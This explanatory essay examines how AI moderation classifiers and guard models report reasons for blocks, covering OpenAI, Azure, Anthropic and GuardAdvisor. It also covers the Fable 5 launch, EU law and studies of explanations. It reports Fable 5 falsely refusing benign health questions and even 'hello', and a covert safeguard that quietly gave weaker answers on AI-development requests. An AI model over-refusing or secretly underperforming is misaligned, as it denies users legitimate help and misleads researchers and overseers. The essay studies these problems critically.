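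OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no label and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. A developer who requests moderation together with a generated answer gets separate results for the input and the output, and so can tell which one the service flagged. The score measures confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how harmful it is. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. This is correct, since the category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, but it gives little reason to think the picture is harmful. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and it tells developers not to treat the scores as automatic decisions to block.

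A code is more reliable in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports precision, averaged over all levels of recall, of 0.95 for sexual content, 0.75 for advice on illicit acts and 0.64 for threatening harassment. OpenAI measured these in 2024 on a test set, so precision in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

Microsoft's content filter for Azure grades text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It returns the category, the level and whether it filtered the text. Microsoft publishes a definition and an example for every level, so someone who learns the level can look up what it means. But the definitions don't always make clear which level applies. Historical references to genocide count as medium-severity violence even if they don't endorse it, while violent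 terms used in a historical context count as safe. A history lesson could apparently fall under either. If the filter blocks it as medium, the block may fit the definition even though the lesson is harmless.

The guidance on thresholds is also confusing. Microsoft describes the "low" setting, which flags the most content, as the least restrictive and the "high" setting as the most restrictive, so the labels seem reversed. Microsoft's 2024 *Transparency Note* promised "clear and understandable explanations" of why the service had flagged content, which overstates what the service provides, a category and a level.

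According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request to a recent Claude model, the developer usually receives one of five category codes and a generic sentence, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The codes cover cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger all of them except the one for extracting reasoning. If a refusal doesn't fit a named category, the code and the sentence are both empty.

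Claude's own refusals and the classifiers' blocks produce the same stop signal, so developers need these codes to see which classifier fired. The code for competing AI models also shows that the block enforces a commercial restriction, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considers the request harmful. But "could enable cyber harm" is a prediction about what someone might do, so users can't check it against the text as they could OpenAI's definition of illicit content, which is content that gives advice or instruction on illicit acts. A sample message in the documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, mentions Anthropic's Usage Policy but doesn't cite a specific clause.

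The table compares these systems with gpt-oss-safeguard, which can cite a numbered rule if the operator asks it to.

| System | What it returns | Cause of the score | Rule broken | Claim to check in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Label and category codes | No | Category | Broad |
| OpenAI moderation | Flag, 13 labels and 13 scores | No | Category | Broad |
| Azure | Severity level in four categories | No | Category and level | Broad, with a published definition |
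| Anthropic's interface | One of five codes, or none, and a generic sentence | No | Policy area | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Rule number and short rationale, if requested | Not reliably | Yes | Often |

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

After Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it notified users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8, but many received no useful reason. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, although the same question later got a normal answer. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quoted a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!" It also quoted an immunologist's complaint that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

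The immunologist's guess has some support. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 during its first four days. The system rerouted 243 of them immediately and cut off another 21 answers partway through, so Fable 5 fully answered fewer than half. It rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer", but only 1 of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. The researchers used the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which over-represented some types of question, but weighting the results to match the full collection of 3,173 hardly changed the overall rate.

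These figures don't show that the word itself caused the flags, because questions containing "cancer" are also about the biology of cancer. Adiniaev and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which feature was responsible. The closest they came to a counterfactual edit was a pair of questions that happened to differ by one word. The system rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but answered the version with "high". But these are different medical questions, and the researchers entered each only once.

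Only the 21 interrupted answers had any output whose features might justify the verdict. The researchers also worried more about these answers than about the immediate blocks, because a reader could see half of a medical answer without the qualification that would have followed.

Another safeguard worked without notifying users. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5's system card described measures against requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would give a less effective answer rather than switch to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

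Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers, including some who usually agree with the company about safety, objected within hours. Because the limits were secret, a researcher testing Fable 5 on AI engineering could publish a low score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. Users also couldn't report false positives they didn't know about, which removed a check on the classifier.

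Anthropic reversed the decision late on 10 June. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It also promised to give a reason for every refusal on its API, the interface that connects developers' software to the model.

Anthropic defended its original choice of invisible safeguards by saying that people can probe a visible one, which makes it easier to work around (quoted in The News International, *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible*, 2026). It said a visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which would mean more false positives until the company improved its classifiers, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner.

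This is a real drawback, and more detailed reasons would probably make it worse. Someone trying to evade a classifier learns more from the exact phrase that raised the score than from a bare block. But the visible switch to another model already reveals that the classifier fired, so adding the category "biology" to a flag on a question about bacteria reveals very little more. The risk of evasion seems a decent reason to withhold scores and trigger phrases, but a weak reason to withhold the category or the rule.

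By the middle of June, Anthropic's documentation included a code for requests about developing competing models, so the company did give a reason, though it explained little. Anthropic didn't then charge for refusals that came before any output. It now charges for them in three categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose categories in which it measures low volumes of false positives, but a low volume doesn't mean that most flags are correct.

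### What European law requires

European Union law gives people a right to reasons in several situations, but an ordinary blocked chatbot answer does not seem to be one of them.

The Digital Services Act has the most detailed requirements. Since 17 February 2024, Article 17 has required hosting services, such as social networks, to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a user's content, or suspend an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automated means. If the content broke the terms, the statement must also cite the term and explain why the content breaks it. A good statement would therefore give the rule and something to check in the text, but it wouldn't have to explain what caused a classifier's score.

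However, Article 17 concerns information that a user provides. The company's model generates a chatbot's answer, so blocking it doesn't seem to restrict anything the user provided. It is less clear whether Article 17 applies if the company deletes a file the user uploaded, or closes an account because of one, since a chatbot service might count as the file's host. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a social network and the network removes it, Article 17 applies as it would to any other post.

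The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, comes closest to requiring an explanation of what caused a verdict. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that use their personal data. The right mainly covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

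The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested the company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, much like reporting a counterfactual edit. A company that claims trade secrets has to submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

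The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a plausible rationale that a model writes to fit a verdict. But the ruling would rarely help a chatbot user. Prompts linked to an account are usually personal data, so the main obstacle is how little the decision affects the user. Getting an answer from Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 is hardly comparable to being refused credit. The ruling might cover the loss of an account needed for work, if no person took a real part in the decision.

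Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. It covers most of those systems, including ones for hiring and credit scoring. Harm classifiers for chatbots aren't on the list, so Article 86 generally doesn't entitle a user to an explanation of a blocked answer, although it might apply if an employer used a classifier's flags to evaluate staff. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III.

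### Whether reasons help people judge a verdict

More reasons don't necessarily lead to better decisions. GloVE's rules, for example, were barely better than an older method at helping people predict a guard model's verdicts. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on professional content moderators. Generic explanations had no effect on the moderators' speed and were often ignored. Structured explanations, which connected parts of a post to the reason it broke the policy, cut decision time by 7.4%. The gain was modest and in speed, not accuracy, but it suggests that a category code adds little for someone who has to read the text anyway.

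Explanations may help users follow the rules. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of future removals. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, so the communities that gave explanations may have differed in other ways. It also did not measure whether explanations helped people recognize wrong decisions.

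Experiments on that second ability are less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

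Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to check factual claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanations. People who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate as those who read the passages, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than people who read the passages. Guards that give arguments for and against a flag may therefore help reviewers somewhat, but reviewers probably still need to read the flagged text.

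Neither experiment involved harm verdicts, and both used older models. If reviewers of flags behave the same way, the effect of persuasive reasons will depend on the classifier's precision. Suppose that, without a reason, a reviewer upholds 85% of correct flags and 40% of false ones. With a persuasive reason, the reviewer upholds 95% of the correct flags and 70% of the false ones. Out of 100 flags, the reviewer would make this many correct decisions:

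| | 80 flags correct | 20 flags correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 80 | 65 |
| Persuasive reason given | 82 | 43 |

A company that tested its rationales on mostly correct flags could conclude that the rationales help reviewers, then find that they make reviewers much worse in ordinary traffic, where most flags may be false.

### Giving the reason to the answering model

The reason can also go to the model that answers the user. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built a guard called GuardAdvisor that reads the prompt and writes a label c and an explanation e. If the guard has a concern, the system puts this advice in front of the user's prompt x, and the answering model f responds to the combined text:

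y = f([risk = c; explanation = e] + x)

A "harmful" label therefore doesn't force a refusal. In one example, the advice steers a creative writing request towards a romantic but non-explicit answer. The guard can also give advice on harmless prompts. If a user asks for a live weather forecast, it can advise the answering model not to present information as current when the model can't check it.

Huang and colleagues first trained the guard on labelled prompts with explanations written by DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the guard only if its label was correct and its explanation agreed with both the label and a reference explanation. This replaced a reward for matching keywords, which the guard could score well on even if its explanation contradicted its label.

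GuardAdvisor writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. But the explanation can affect the model's answer, so a bad one may do more damage here than in a notice to the user. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice. On prompts with typos and other noise, the answers with GuardAdvisor's advice were better in 63% of cases and worse in 34%. When GPT-4o wrote the advice, they were better in only 39% and worse in 59%. On prompts that tested honesty, such as the weather request, the answers with GuardAdvisor's advice were better in 69% of cases and worse in 28%.

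All these prompts were harmless. The main results don't include a similar comparison for harmful prompts, or a count of refusals before and after the advice, so there is little evidence yet for the paper's claim that the method reduces needless refusals while maintaining safety. GuardAdvisor correctly labelled 95% of harmless test prompts and 86% of harmful ones, compared with 64% and 94% for Llama Guard 4, so it wrongly flags far fewer harmless prompts but misses more harmful ones. The answering model gets no warning about the harmful prompts GuardAdvisor misses, and it may not follow the advice about those GuardAdvisor catches.

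This makes the method better suited to ambiguous requests than to requests for help with weapons, where a company would want a block that doesn't depend on the answering model's judgement. It also adds only about 3% to the response time when 1% of prompts are harmful. But the advice goes to the model, and the user may never see it. If the answer explains what it leaves out and why, the user can check and contest that explanation. If the answer is just more cautious, the user is in much the same position as someone affected by Fable 5's invisible safeguard.
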